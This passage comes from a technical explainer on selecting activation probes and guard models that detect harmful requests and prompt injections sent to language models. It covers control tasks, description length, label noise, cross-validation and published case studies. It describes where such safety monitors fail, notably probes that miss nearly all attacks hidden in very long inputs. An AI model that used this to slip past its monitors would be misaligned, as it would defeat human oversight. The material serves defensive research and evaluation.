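A developer could adapt the test to red-team data by giving each source request a random label, shared by all its wordings, and using random folds. Any accuracy above 50% would come from recognising requests. If a probe recognises a share *q* of the items and guesses the rest, its accuracy is (1 + *q*)/2, so 80% accuracy would mean it recognises 60% of them. The test shows how much a probe can memorise, but the probe may memorise less with the real labels, which have an easier pattern to learn.

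*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants of earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. A developer could similarly shuffle labels within each attack template to check that a probe does more than recognise templates. Shuffling within source requests would change nothing, because all wordings of a request have the same label.

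In a control task, all items in the same group have to get the same random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, describes a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs. A developer who followed that description might give each item its own random label. No probe could then predict the labels of new items, so every probe would appear equally unable to memorise.

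Selectivity is also a poor basis for comparing a probe with a guard model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompted an entire language model to tag words, and it got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.8 points less than for the real ones. By selectivity it was the worst method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper concluded that random labels don't guarantee that the probe alone did the learning. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task is nothing like natural language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb.

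### Online description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the length of the message needed to send the labels. Their online version avoids having to send the weights. The sender and the receiver agree in advance on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed, and then do the following:

1. Send the first 0.1% of the labels without any model, at one bit each if there are two classes.
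2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe's predictions to encode the next block of labels. A label to which it gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits.
4. Add the new labels to the training data, retrain from the start, and repeat. Each round roughly doubles the number of labels sent, so ten rounds cover all the data.

If the blocks end at items *t*₁ to *t*ₛ and there are *K* classes, the total is

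$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where *θᵢ* stands for the probe trained on the first *tᵢ* items. There is no separate charge for complexity. A probe that needs many examples makes poor predictions early on, and those cost extra bits. In effect, the method adds up the log loss along the learning curve.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger network, which has two hidden layers:

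| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0, the network was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. Accuracy at that layer was higher for the random tags in eight of ten network designs, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length also distinguished layers 1 and 2, whose ranking by accuracy changed with the random seed.

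Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly but uses less precision for the more uncertain ones. It gave similar results and also removed hidden units that the task didn't need. In the probe on layer 1, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

With red-team data, all wordings of a source request should go in the same block. Otherwise a probe could shorten the message by recognising new wordings of requests whose labels the sender has already transmitted. Random folds create the same problem.

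### Reading a representation or detecting harm

Control tasks measure how easily a type of probe memorises labels, and description length measures how much effort it takes to learn the labels from the activations. Both help researchers find out what the activations contain. A probe that computes the answer itself makes that harder, but a developer who wants to stop attacks has no reason to avoid one that also works on new attacks.

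A property can also be easy to read from activations without giving a usable detector. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes that separated broad sets of harmful and harmless requests well. The researchers then paired 70 harmful requests with 70 harmless ones on the same topics. With the threshold set on the original data, the probe for a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. A short code length on the original data would not have revealed this failure, because topic alone could explain most of the labels there.

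The online code can also favour the wrong detector when labels are plentiful. In Wu and Wei's experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model, the smaller probe was better with few labels, and the larger one overtook it at about 9,100 labels. Just past that point, the larger probe makes better predictions, but its total code length may still be greater because it predicted worse early on. Those early mistakes don't matter to the developer, who will deploy only the final probe.

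Wu and Wei fitted learning curves to smaller language models and used them to predict which probe would be better on the next larger one. The prediction was right, or wrong by no more than 0.005 in AUROC, in 82% of 200 random cases. A fixed rule that switched to the larger probe at 10,000 labels met the same standard in 68%.

### What simplicity means for different detectors

Any complexity penalty has to put the candidates in order, and the three in the running example have no single order. The last column in this table uses invented figures for how much a candidate depends on its particular training data:

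| Candidate | Trained weights | Added computation | Classifications that change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, linear probe | 8,192 | Almost none | 5% |
| B, attention probe | 16,384 | Almost none | 8% |
| C, fine-tuned guard model | About 7 billion | A full run of a second model | 3% |

A developer would measure the last column by retraining each candidate several times, leaving out different source requests each time, and finding the percentage of validation items that two copies classify differently. C could well be the most stable despite having the most weights, because it starts from a model that already represents the requests well. A guard model that the developer only prompts would score 0%, since it isn't trained on the developer's data. A linear probe with 8,192 weights and little regularisation can fit any labels for 2,000 items, so it may change a lot between copies.

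The order by computation reverses if the company has to monitor a model whose activations it cannot access. The company would need to run a 70-billion-parameter model just for the probe, so C would require the least computation.

A detector's running cost matters for the budget, and its sensitivity to the training data matters for overfitting. The number of weights is a poor guide to either. Low sensitivity to the training data isn't enough on its own, because a detector that never flags anything also stays the same when that data changes.

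### Penalties compared with cross-validation

Even where everyone agrees on the order of complexity, penalties can fail badly. Kearns and colleagues compared structural risk minimisation, MDL and cross-validation with a single 10% holdout. They used Kearns's artificial problem of alternating segments, with 100 segments, and measured complexity by the number of times a model's label switches. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the best method depended on the number of items:

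- Below about 1,000 items, MDL had the lowest error. Structural risk minimisation chose models with too few switches.
- From about 1,000 to 2,500, structural risk minimisation was best. MDL was stuck at around 20% error because it chose models that reproduced every flipped label.
- Above about 2,500, all three did about equally well.

Cross-validation was never the best but always stayed fairly close to whichever penalty was.

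It seems odd that a rule meant to reward simplicity would reproduce every wrong label. For a model with *d* switches, the message length per item is *H*(*ê*) + *H*(*d*/*n*), where

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With 2,000 items, a model with about 100 switches disagrees with the 20% of labels that were flipped and needs 1.01 bits per item. A model that fits every label has about 676 switches but leaves no labels to correct, so it needs only 0.92 bits per item, and MDL chooses it. With 4,000 items, the smaller model needs 0.89 bits per item and the larger one 0.91, so MDL chooses the smaller model, which is the right one. When the labels are noisier, MDL needs more items to choose correctly. With 40% of labels flipped, it was still fitting the noise at 15,000 items, and the formula suggests that it would continue to do so until about 35,500.

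Changing the penalties didn't solve the problem. When Kearns and colleagues halved the penalty in structural risk minimisation, the method did better with few items but then overfit over a long range of larger sample sizes. When they raised MDL's penalty, it tended to add too few switches.

They also proved that the difficulty is general. Their theorem covers every rule that chooses a model by minimising some function *G*(*ê*, *d*/*n*) that increases with both the training error and the complexity. For any sample size, there are two problems such that every rule of this kind has an error well above the best possible on at least one of them:

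1. In the first, every correct label is "negative", and some labels are flipped at random. The simplest model is right, but the training error falls steadily as models become more complex and fit the flipped labels.
2. In the second, the label depends on whether the number of ones among the first *n*/2 digits of a binary string is odd or even. A model that uses fewer digits is useless, so the training error stays level until complexity reaches *n*/2, where it drops to zero.

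A rule that gets the second problem right must prefer a model with no training errors and a complexity of *n*/2 to simpler models with a moderate training error. In the first problem, a model of complexity *n*/2 again has no training errors, and the simplest models have an even higher training error than in the second. The rule must therefore reject the simplest models there too, although they are the right choice. Cross-validation does well on both problems because it tests on held-out items whether the extra complexity helped.

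Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that they had to tailor the two problems to the sample size and that the second is unusual. The theorem covers AIC and BIC only if their measure of fit depends only on the number of training mistakes.

Cross-validation has a weakness too. If *h* is the share of items held out, its error is, with high probability, at most

$$\text{error of any other method on }(1-h)n\text{ items}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{h\,n}}\right)$$

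The "other method" must never choose an absurdly complex model. The first term is a problem if learning improves suddenly, so that *n* items are enough for a good model but (1 − *h*)*n* are not. Kearns and colleagues were more confident in an earlier conference version, where they said that the evidence favoured cross-validation. In the 1997 paper, they say that both approaches have a serious weakness.

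Sudden improvements seem unlikely for probes. Under the formula that Wu and Wei fitted to their larger probe, holding out a fifth of the labels lowers AUROC by at most about 0.03, although the formula's average error was similar. The bound also assumes that items are independent, and rewordings of the same request are not.

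## Whether noisy data favour simpler models

People often argue for simple detectors because complex ones fit the noise in the labels. The strength of this argument depends on which labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors in the training labels make flexible detectors worse, so a simpler one may be the best. Random errors in the validation labels make the detectors harder to compare but don't change them. If the training and validation labels share systematic errors, a flexible detector can learn those errors and get a better validation score by repeating them.

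### Random errors in the training labels

A probe trained by least squares makes the first effect easy to calculate. Code harmful as +1 and benign as −1, with half of the items in each class. Suppose the best possible weights would explain a share *R*² of the variance in the true labels, and a random share *η* of the *n* training labels are flipped. After rescaling the scores, the squared error of a probe with *p* weights, measured against the true labels, is roughly

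$$(1-R^2)+\frac{p}{n}\left(\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}-R^2\right)$$

The first term is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The second comes from fitting *p* weights to a limited sample, and it grows with both the number of weights and the share of flipped labels. Here are two invented probes trained on 2,000 items:

| Flipped labels | Small probe (50 weights, R² = 0.6) | Large probe (300 weights, R² = 0.7) |
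|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.410 | 0.345 |
| 5% | 0.416 | 0.380 |
| 10% | 0.424 | 0.429 |
| 20% | 0.454 | 0.612 |

With 2,000 training items, the small probe becomes the better one at about 9% flipped labels. With 20,000, it would take about 33%. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that label noise forces the user to simplify even if a complex process generated the data. In this example, at 20% flipped labels, that is true with 2,000 items but not with 20,000.

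The developer can benefit from this without a special preference for simplicity. If the small probe is better, it will tend to have the lower validation error, even when the validation labels also contain random errors. Always favouring the small probe would help when there are too few validation items to show the difference, but it would do harm when training items are plentiful.

### The set of near-optimal models

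The best-developed theory linking noise to simplicity comes from Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. It concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training error is within a chosen tolerance *θ* of the lowest:

$$\{f:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

Here *L̂* is the share of training items that a model gets wrong, and *f̂* is the model with the lowest share. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of all models of a given type that belong to the set. If the ratio is large, the set is more likely to include a simple model. The theory connects noise to simplicity in four steps:

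1. Random label errors raise the variance of a model's loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.
2. Higher variance lets training error and true error differ more.
3. Cross-validation reveals the difference, so the analyst switches to a simpler type of model.
4. Among simpler models, a larger fraction is near-optimal, so an even simpler one may do about as well.

For step 2, Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every model in the set of truly near-optimal models satisfies

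$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\le\frac{2}{3n}\ln\frac{|R|}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

where *L* is the true error, |*R*| is the number of models in that set and *σ*² is the largest variance among them. For a detector with a true error of 5.6%, flipping 20% of the labels raises the variance from 0.05 to 0.18, which nearly doubles the second term. This is only an upper limit, so the actual overfitting could grow less.

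The evidence for steps 3 and 4 comes mainly from decision trees. As the researchers flipped more labels in four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees. They also proved that the Rashomon ratio is larger for shallower trees, under assumptions about the features and about how clearly each leaf favours one class. In calculations on 19 datasets, the ratio also fell as trees went from one level to seven and as linear models went from one feature to four.

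Step 3 is ordinary cross-validation, so the theory predicts which models will tend to do best in validation when the data are noisy. It gives no reason to overrule a validation result that favours a complex model.

A second finding seems to offer such a reason. When the researchers kept the type of model fixed and flipped up to 25% of the labels, the number of near-optimal trees generally grew. But random flips shrink every gap in expected error to 1 − 2*η* of its true size, while the tolerance *θ* stays the same. In the running example, with 5% of the labels wrong at random, B's true error rate is 0.9 points higher than C's, and A's is 2.2 points higher. With a tolerance of one point and correct labels, only B joins C in the set. At 30% flips the measured gaps are 0.4 and 0.9 points, so A joins too, although its true error rate is still 2.2 points higher than C's. At least part of the growth,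 then, occurs only because noisier labels make it harder to tell models apart.

### A fixed penalty becomes stronger

Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, worked out how much simpler the chosen model gets. Suppose a developer minimises the error plus *λ* times some measure of complexity *R*(*f*). With random flips, the expected error is *η* + (1 − 2*η*)*L*(*f*). Dropping the constant and dividing by 1 − 2*η* shows that the developer is really minimising

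$$L(f)+\frac{\lambda}{1-2\eta}R(f)$$

The noise acts like a larger penalty on complexity. This holds for any type of model and any measure of complexity, if the loss counts mistakes.

Suppose the developer in the running example requires each step up in complexity, from A to B or from B to C, to reduce the error by at least 0.85 points. C's true lead over B is 0.89 points, so with correct labels the developer would choose C. With 5% of labels flipped, the measured lead is 0.80 points, so the developer chooses B. If a reduction of 0.85 points is enough to justify the extra computation, B is the wrong choice. Multiplying the 0.85-point penalty by 0.9 would correct the choice.

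Boner and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The model chosen under noise is either exactly as complex and accurate as before, or simpler and less accurate on the original labels. The theorem explains why noisy data lead people to simpler models, but it doesn't show that the simpler models are better.

Their experiments used eight datasets on criminal reoffending and credit. With up to 30% of the labels flipped, the best decision trees lost leaves about as fast as the formula predicts, while their accuracy on test data stayed stable. However, the researchers trained each tree on 250 differently flipped copies of the data joined together, to approximate the average over all possible flips. This averaging keeps a tree from memorising any one set of wrong labels. A developer has only one copy, and the researchers acknowledge that small samples may then behave differently.

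### Assumptions that a probe breaks

Probes usually learn by minimising log loss rather than the number of mistakes, and both papers say that extending their results to losses of this kind is difficult. Least squares with a ridge penalty shows how much the loss matters. The weights are

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where *X* holds the activations and *y* the labels, coded as +1 and −1. Random flips multiply the average value of each label by 1 − 2*η*, and the formula is linear in *y*, so they multiply the average of every weight by the same factor. All the scores shrink together, and with the threshold at zero every item keeps its classification. On average, the noise has not simplified this probe at all. It only adds variance, which the first table already counts.

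The theorems about training linear models with continuous losses concern noise in the input features. Semenova and colleagues prove that this noise, when random, raises the Rashomon ratio for ridge regression, because it acts like a stronger penalty. Boner and colleagues have a similar result for the exponential loss. Noise of variance *σ*² in each feature multiplies that loss on average by exp(*σ*²‖*w*‖²/2), which penalises large weights more heavily. But the noise in red-team data is in the labels, since the activations for a given text are essentially the same each time.

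Both papers also assume independent items and mostly use tables with few features. When one wrong decision about a source request mislabels all 20 of its wordings, the label errors are not independent. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually reproduce any labels for 2,000 unrelated items, so countless probes have zero training error whether or not the labels are noisy. Counting the probes that are near-optimal on the training set would therefore reveal little about which ones work on new requests.

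### Random errors in the validation labels

Random errors in the validation labels shrink the measured gaps between candidates but leave their expected order unchanged, as the contamination formula showed. When the data can't separate two candidates, choosing the simpler one saves computation, but the more complex one's measured lead may be real.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiment on probes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Ideally, each latent represents one recognisable concept. The researchers hoped that probes reading only a few latents would cope better with scarce or noisy data than probes reading the raw activations.

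They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and imitated a developer choosing among five baseline methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. Each method had ten settings. For every task, they kept the method with the highest validation AUROC and measured it on test data. They then added probes that read 16 or 128 latents to the options and repeated the selection.

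With plentiful, balanced and correctly labelled data, validation selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance. Extra options can lower performance because each one might score best on validation by luck. Most tasks had about 1,000 training items, a fifth of which were held out for validation, and at an AUROC of 0.9, a score from 205 items has a standard error of about 0.02. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage, but the autoencoder probes also did worse in direct comparisons on test data, so noisy selection was not the main reason for the probes' poor results.

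To study label noise, the researchers randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the training and validation labels and left the test labels intact. In this experiment they stopped using validation scores to choose methods, because they reasoned that a developer would use whatever had worked best elsewhere rather than let corrupted scores "arbitrarily choose a method". They compared logistic regression directly with one 128-latent probe.

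"Arbitrarily" is too strong for random flips below 50%. Suppose one probe has a true AUROC of 0.92 and another 0.90, and their measured scores have a correlation of 0.8. The table shows roughly how often validation would pick the better one:

| Flipped labels | Expected gap | 205 items | 2,050 items | 20,500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 0.012 | 71% | 96% | over 99% |
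| 40% | 0.004 | 56% | 69% | 94% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With 205 items and 40% of labels flipped, the choice is close to random, so the researchers' caution made sense for their small validation sets. But more items would solve this problem. The paper's general procedure also uses validation scores to set the strength of each probe's penalty, so that setting apparently still depended on the noisy labels.

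On average, logistic regression on the raw activations beat the 128-latent probe under label noise, although it had far more weights. This is some evidence against a general rule that noise favours the model with fewer weights. It isn't decisive, because the 128-latent probe also depends on a large autoencoder, and logistic regression had its own regularisation penalty.

### Systematic errors that a model can learn

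The objection to validation is much stronger when the label errors follow a pattern. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined seven language-model benchmarks and traced wrong labels to mechanical labelling rules, errors copied from older datasets and items with no single defensible answer. The first two causes could easily affect both a developer's training and validation labels.

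Labelling errors in safety datasets seem to follow patterns too. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that auditors reversed 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat, two widely used datasets. The audit concentrated on items that the CourtGuard system flagged as violations despite their labels, so it mostly looked for harmful items labelled benign. Ferrao and colleagues' relabelling of prompts gives clearer evidence of a pattern. They changed labels from safe to harmful more than twice as often for adversarial prompts as for the others, a difference that random errors would be unlikely to produce.

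Suppose a labelling rule in the running example put the wrong label on 100 of the 2,000 validation items and on the same share of the training items. The more flexible the candidate, the more of the rule it has learned:

| Candidate | Errors on 1,900 correct labels | Errors on 100 wrong labels | Measured error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 20 | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| B | 151 | 35 | 10.8% | 9.3% |
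| C | 150 | 50 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The true order is the reverse of the measured one, so preferring simplicity would help here. In general, if the complex candidate's error rate is lower by *g* on correctly labelled items and higher by *h* on mislabelled ones, the simple candidate is better once the share of mislabelled items exceeds

$$N^*=\frac{g}{g+h}$$

For A and C, *g* is about 0.5 points and *h* is 30 points, so the threshold is only 1.7%.

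The best-known evidence that noisy data can favour simpler models comes from image recognition. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had crowdworkers check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. In ImageNet, the workers agreed on a different label for 1,428 images, or 2.9% of those left after the researchers removed ambiguous images.

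Correcting those labels left the overall ranking of 34 networks essentially unchanged. On the 1,428 images alone, however, the corrections moved NASNet from first place to 29th and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, from last to first. The researchers then simulated noisier test sets by removing correctly labelled images. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when mislabelled images made up 9% of the set. By the formula above, its lead on the mislabelled images must have been about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the rest. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network overtook a larger one when the share of mislabelled images rose by five percentage points.

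The way the images were selected may have exaggerated the change in ranking. The flagging algorithm used a ResNet-50, and the workers were shown its preferred label as the alternative to the original, so the corrected set probably favours networks that resemble a ResNet-50. This could help explain why NASNet fell, but it less easily explains why ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50. Northcutt and colleagues also leave open whether the larger networks had overfitted the training labels, whether their designers had tuned them too closely to the benchmark, or whether the corrected labels differ from those the networks learned from.

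Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar with probes. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a classifier using a single latent beat a 128-latent probe, which in turn beat logistic regression on the raw activations. But with only two classes, a classifier is right about a mislabelled item whenever it disagrees with the label. Random guessing would score 50% on such items, and a classifier that reproduced every label would score zero, so weak classifiers look good on this subset. Across all the sentences, the three classifiers had about the same accuracy.

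### Which candidate learned from the labels

Later studies suggest that size matters less than whether a model learned from the faulty labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored 103 image models on part of a deliberately difficult test set. Correcting the labels changed accuracy more than rankings, and the top ten models moved by at most two places. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared nine language-model classifiers on original and corrected labels. Most were large models given only a prompt, while others were fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a much smaller model. The ranking changed and scores generally rose, which the paper takes as a sign that the large models were better than people had thought.

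The prompted models hadn't been fine-tuned on the dataset's labels, so they had less opportunity to learn its annotators' habits, whereas all the ImageNet networks had trained on ImageNet's own labels. If this explanation is right, a large guard model that the developer only prompts may be less affected by a red-team dataset's errors than a small probe trained on that dataset, unless the guard model makes the same mistakes as the judge that wrote the labels. Simple models can also learn errors that follow a simple rule. If an annotator marked every request that mentions explosives as harmful, even a linear probe could easily learn to do the same. No published study appears to have compared probes and guard models on red-team data before and after its labels were corrected, so these conclusions about safety classifiers are inferences.

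When the training labels are the problem, correcting them may help more than choosing a simpler model. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) used recent language models to relabel a standard training set for classifiers that decide which meaning of a word a sentence uses. They then retrained three older classifiers without changing their design. All three improved by several F1 points on test sets that were not part of the relabelling.

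Correcting the test labels fairly is harder. In the same study, experts reviewed only test items on which a panel of models disagreed with the existing label. Philippov and colleagues point out that every correction therefore moved a label towards an answer that at least one leading language model preferred, which gives such models an advantage. Relabelling a random sample avoids this bias and lets the developer estimate *g* and *h* for any two candidates. At a 5% error rate, though, 400 relabelled items would include only about 20 wrong labels, so *h* would have a standard error of more than ten points. The developer could detect a difference as large as the one between A and C, but not a small one.

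## Three published selections and what their tests showed

Three published studies describe how researchers chose a detector from many candidates and how it then performed on new data. None used the one-standard-error rule or a complexity penalty. The researchers mostly kept the detector that scored best, so their results show what can go wrong with that approach and whether preferring simpler detectors would have helped.

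### A layer and a pooling rule

McKenzie and colleagues chose the layer for their probe by cross-validation on about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o. They chose the pooling rule by mean AUROC on 1,908 development items from four existing datasets, including medical notes and chatbot conversations. The test items came from the same four datasets and two others.

Layer 31 was chosen with an early probe design. The later run favoured layer 30, but accuracy fell only slowly after that peak, so keeping layer 31 probably did little harm. The best layer for synthetic texts may not be the best for real ones, however. The probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on synthetic test data but only about 0.916 on the real test sets, so the cross-validation compared layers on mostly easy items. GPT-4o had also written the texts in pairs based on related situations, and random folds would have put the two texts of many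 pairs in different folds.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) had an explicit rule for choosing among nearly tied layers. Most layers scored close to 1.0 on held-out training data, so the researchers considered every layer within 0.005 of the best and chose the one nearest the middle of the model. The rule keeps meaningless score differences from deciding the choice, but it can't show which layer does best on harder items. Across six models, the standard probe's median AUROC was 0.99 in the usual evaluation and 0.87 when the researchers compared each attack with a matching clean input.

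For the pooling rule, the attention probe won on the development data with a mean AUROC above 0.95. On the test data, the softmax probe scored slightly higher. It gives more weight to the tokens that themselves score highest:

$$s=\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,w^\top x_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\exp(w^\top x_j/\varphi)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(w^\top x_i/\varphi)}$$

Here *φ* is a fixed setting that controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The softmax probe did better on the test than the attention probe, and it is simpler because it learns one list of 8,192 weights instead of two.

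The reversal is not surprising, because McKenzie and colleagues describe the attention probe's advantage as small, and a mean AUROC near 0.95 on these four datasets would have a standard error of about 0.006 even if the development items were independent. Part of the reversal also seems to come from a dataset of social media posts about mental health, which had no development items. On that dataset, the softmax probe beat a small fine-tuned language model, but the attention probe did not.

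The amount of training data mattered more. With few examples, the mean probe was the best of those compared, and the attention and softmax probes overtook it only with more data. The mean and softmax probes have the same number of weights, so weight count can't explain this. A more likely explanation is that the softmax probe also has to learn which tokens to emphasise, which it does badly until its scores are good.

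*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reused the same training data with a different language model. On held-out items of the same kind, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.996 and the mean probe 0.993. On chatbot conversations from one of the real datasets, the mean probe did better, with 0.774 to the attention probe's 0.755. Both gaps are small, but a developer who chose the probe with the higher score on the first set would have picked the one that did worse on the second.

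### One model's labels

GPT-4o labelled the training, development and test data. To check its labels, the paper's main contributors rated 20 items from each of the six evaluation datasets, with two people rating each item. They agreed with GPT-4o on whether an item was high-stakes 86.7% of the time, but with each other 77.6% of the time.

These two figures give a rough estimate of how often GPT-4o was wrong. If the two people made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about 13% of the time, since they disagreed on 22.4% of items. Their mistakes would then explain nearly all of their 13.3% disagreement with GPT-4o, leaving it an error rate below 1%. However, the margin of error on the 86.7% agreement rate is almost nine points, so GPT-4o's error rate could be as high as about 12%. People and GPT-4o may also make the same mistakes, which this check can't detect. Agreement was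 lowest on a multilingual red-team dataset, where the two people agreed on only 58% of items.

All the probes were trained on GPT-4o's labels, so comparing them with one another is reasonably fair. Comparing them with prompted language models is less fair, because only the probes could learn GPT-4o's labeling patterns. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may reproduce GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes.

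Removing the ambiguous items, which GPT-4o had rated between 4 and 7 or with low confidence, affects both the difficulty of the test and the thresholds. (For the evaluation data, the paper gives the minimum confidence as 6 in one place and 8 in another.) A threshold set to flag 1% of clearly low-stakes items will probably flag more than 1% of real traffic, which includes doubtful cases.

### The best of 100 seeds

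Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each design, they trained 100 probes with different random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. In this study, "loss" means a weighted error rate. The published test losses match the formula

$$\text{test loss}=\frac{50\,F_{\text{ordinary}}+2\,F_{\text{hard}}+5\,M}{57}$$

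where *F* is the average false positive rate on ordinary traffic or on hard negatives, and *M* is the average miss rate over five sets of attacks.

Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss, rather than the seed with the median loss, lowered test loss by 0.008 on average. The median reduction was only 0.003, because two designs whose results varied widely accounted for about 70% of the total gain. For one linear design, the chosen seed did slightly worse on the test than the median seed. Choosing each design's best seed on the test data would have lowered test loss by about 0.021 on average. Choosing by validation loss achieved roughly a third of that reduction, although some of the best seed's lead on the test is luck.

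Architecture made a much larger difference than the choice of seed. The paper reports a median-seed test loss of 0.064 for the mean linear probe and 0.025 for the best design. But its detailed results list 0.027 for the best design's median seed, and 0.025 only for seeds chosen by validation. With either figure, changing the architecture reduced the loss by more than ten times as much as the median gain from choosing a seed.

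Some of that improvement may come from a poorly trained linear probe. When Kramár and colleagues tried their designs on other datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression, which is also linear, had reached about 0.95 in earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for probes with at least ten or a hundred times as many weights. A comparison like this underrates the simple candidate if the developer put more effort into tuning the complex ones.

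The researchers also ran an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. The researchers believe that much of the early improvement came from lucky seeds, and the designs improved less on the main test than in the search. Such over-optimistic search scores are expected when the same validation data is reused to guide each new design, and the team reduced the problem by scoring each design with several seeds.

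### Long inputs missing from validation

According to the paper's overview of its data, the validation set contained only short attacks and short ordinary requests. An appendix also lists long inputs in a validation split, but doesn't explain the discrepancy. The test set added multi-turn conversations, disguised attacks and very long inputs, with a request placed among entire code repositories. The long benign inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

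The second column below gives the result of the validation formula, (50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate)/55, on the published test results for short inputs. A developer who had only short inputs would compare the probes by these values. The MultiMax design adds up the highest token score from each of several learned scoring rules, called heads.

| Probe | Loss on short inputs | Long attacks missed | Long benign inputs flagged | Full test loss |
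|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 2.2% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 1.2% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Selected probe | 1.4% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.9% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |

The attention probe is slightly better on short inputs than the probe the researchers eventually selected, but it misses 88% of long attacks. The MultiMax probe beats the linear one on short inputs but would be unusable on long ones. Adding more short inputs to the validation set would only have made a developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

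The averaging explains the misses. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens, and an attention probe gives each of them 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the attack gets 98% of the total weight. In one of 900,000 tokens, it gets about 5%, and the harmless code determines the score. A plain average dilutes the attack even more. Taking a maximum avoids this, but among 900,000 tokens, some harmless token is far more likely to score high by accident, which is probably why MultiMax flagged so much.

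The selected probe is a compromise that calculates an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. The published percentages imply that the test had 231 long attacks, of which this probe missed 7 and the attention probe missed 203. That gap is too large to be due to sampling chance, even if many of the 231 attacks are versions of the same requests.

Kramár and colleagues designed the selected probe because they knew that existing probes failed on long inputs, and AlphaEvolve's search used some long inputs for validation. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that short validation items are enough to find a good detector. Someone with only the short data would have had no reason to prefer windows. The researchers also trained an attention probe on data that included long inputs. It missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training took 22 times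 as much compute.

The test loss also gives little weight to these failures. It includes 1/57 of the miss rate on each of the five attack sets, so missing 88% of long attacks adds only about 1.5 points to the attention probe's loss. An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a fifth of that weight, and the attention probe ranked third although it missed 92% of long attacks. The researchers increased the weight because miss rates were extremely high, and they report both sets of results. A developer who looks only at the total loss could deploy a detector that misses almost all long attacks.

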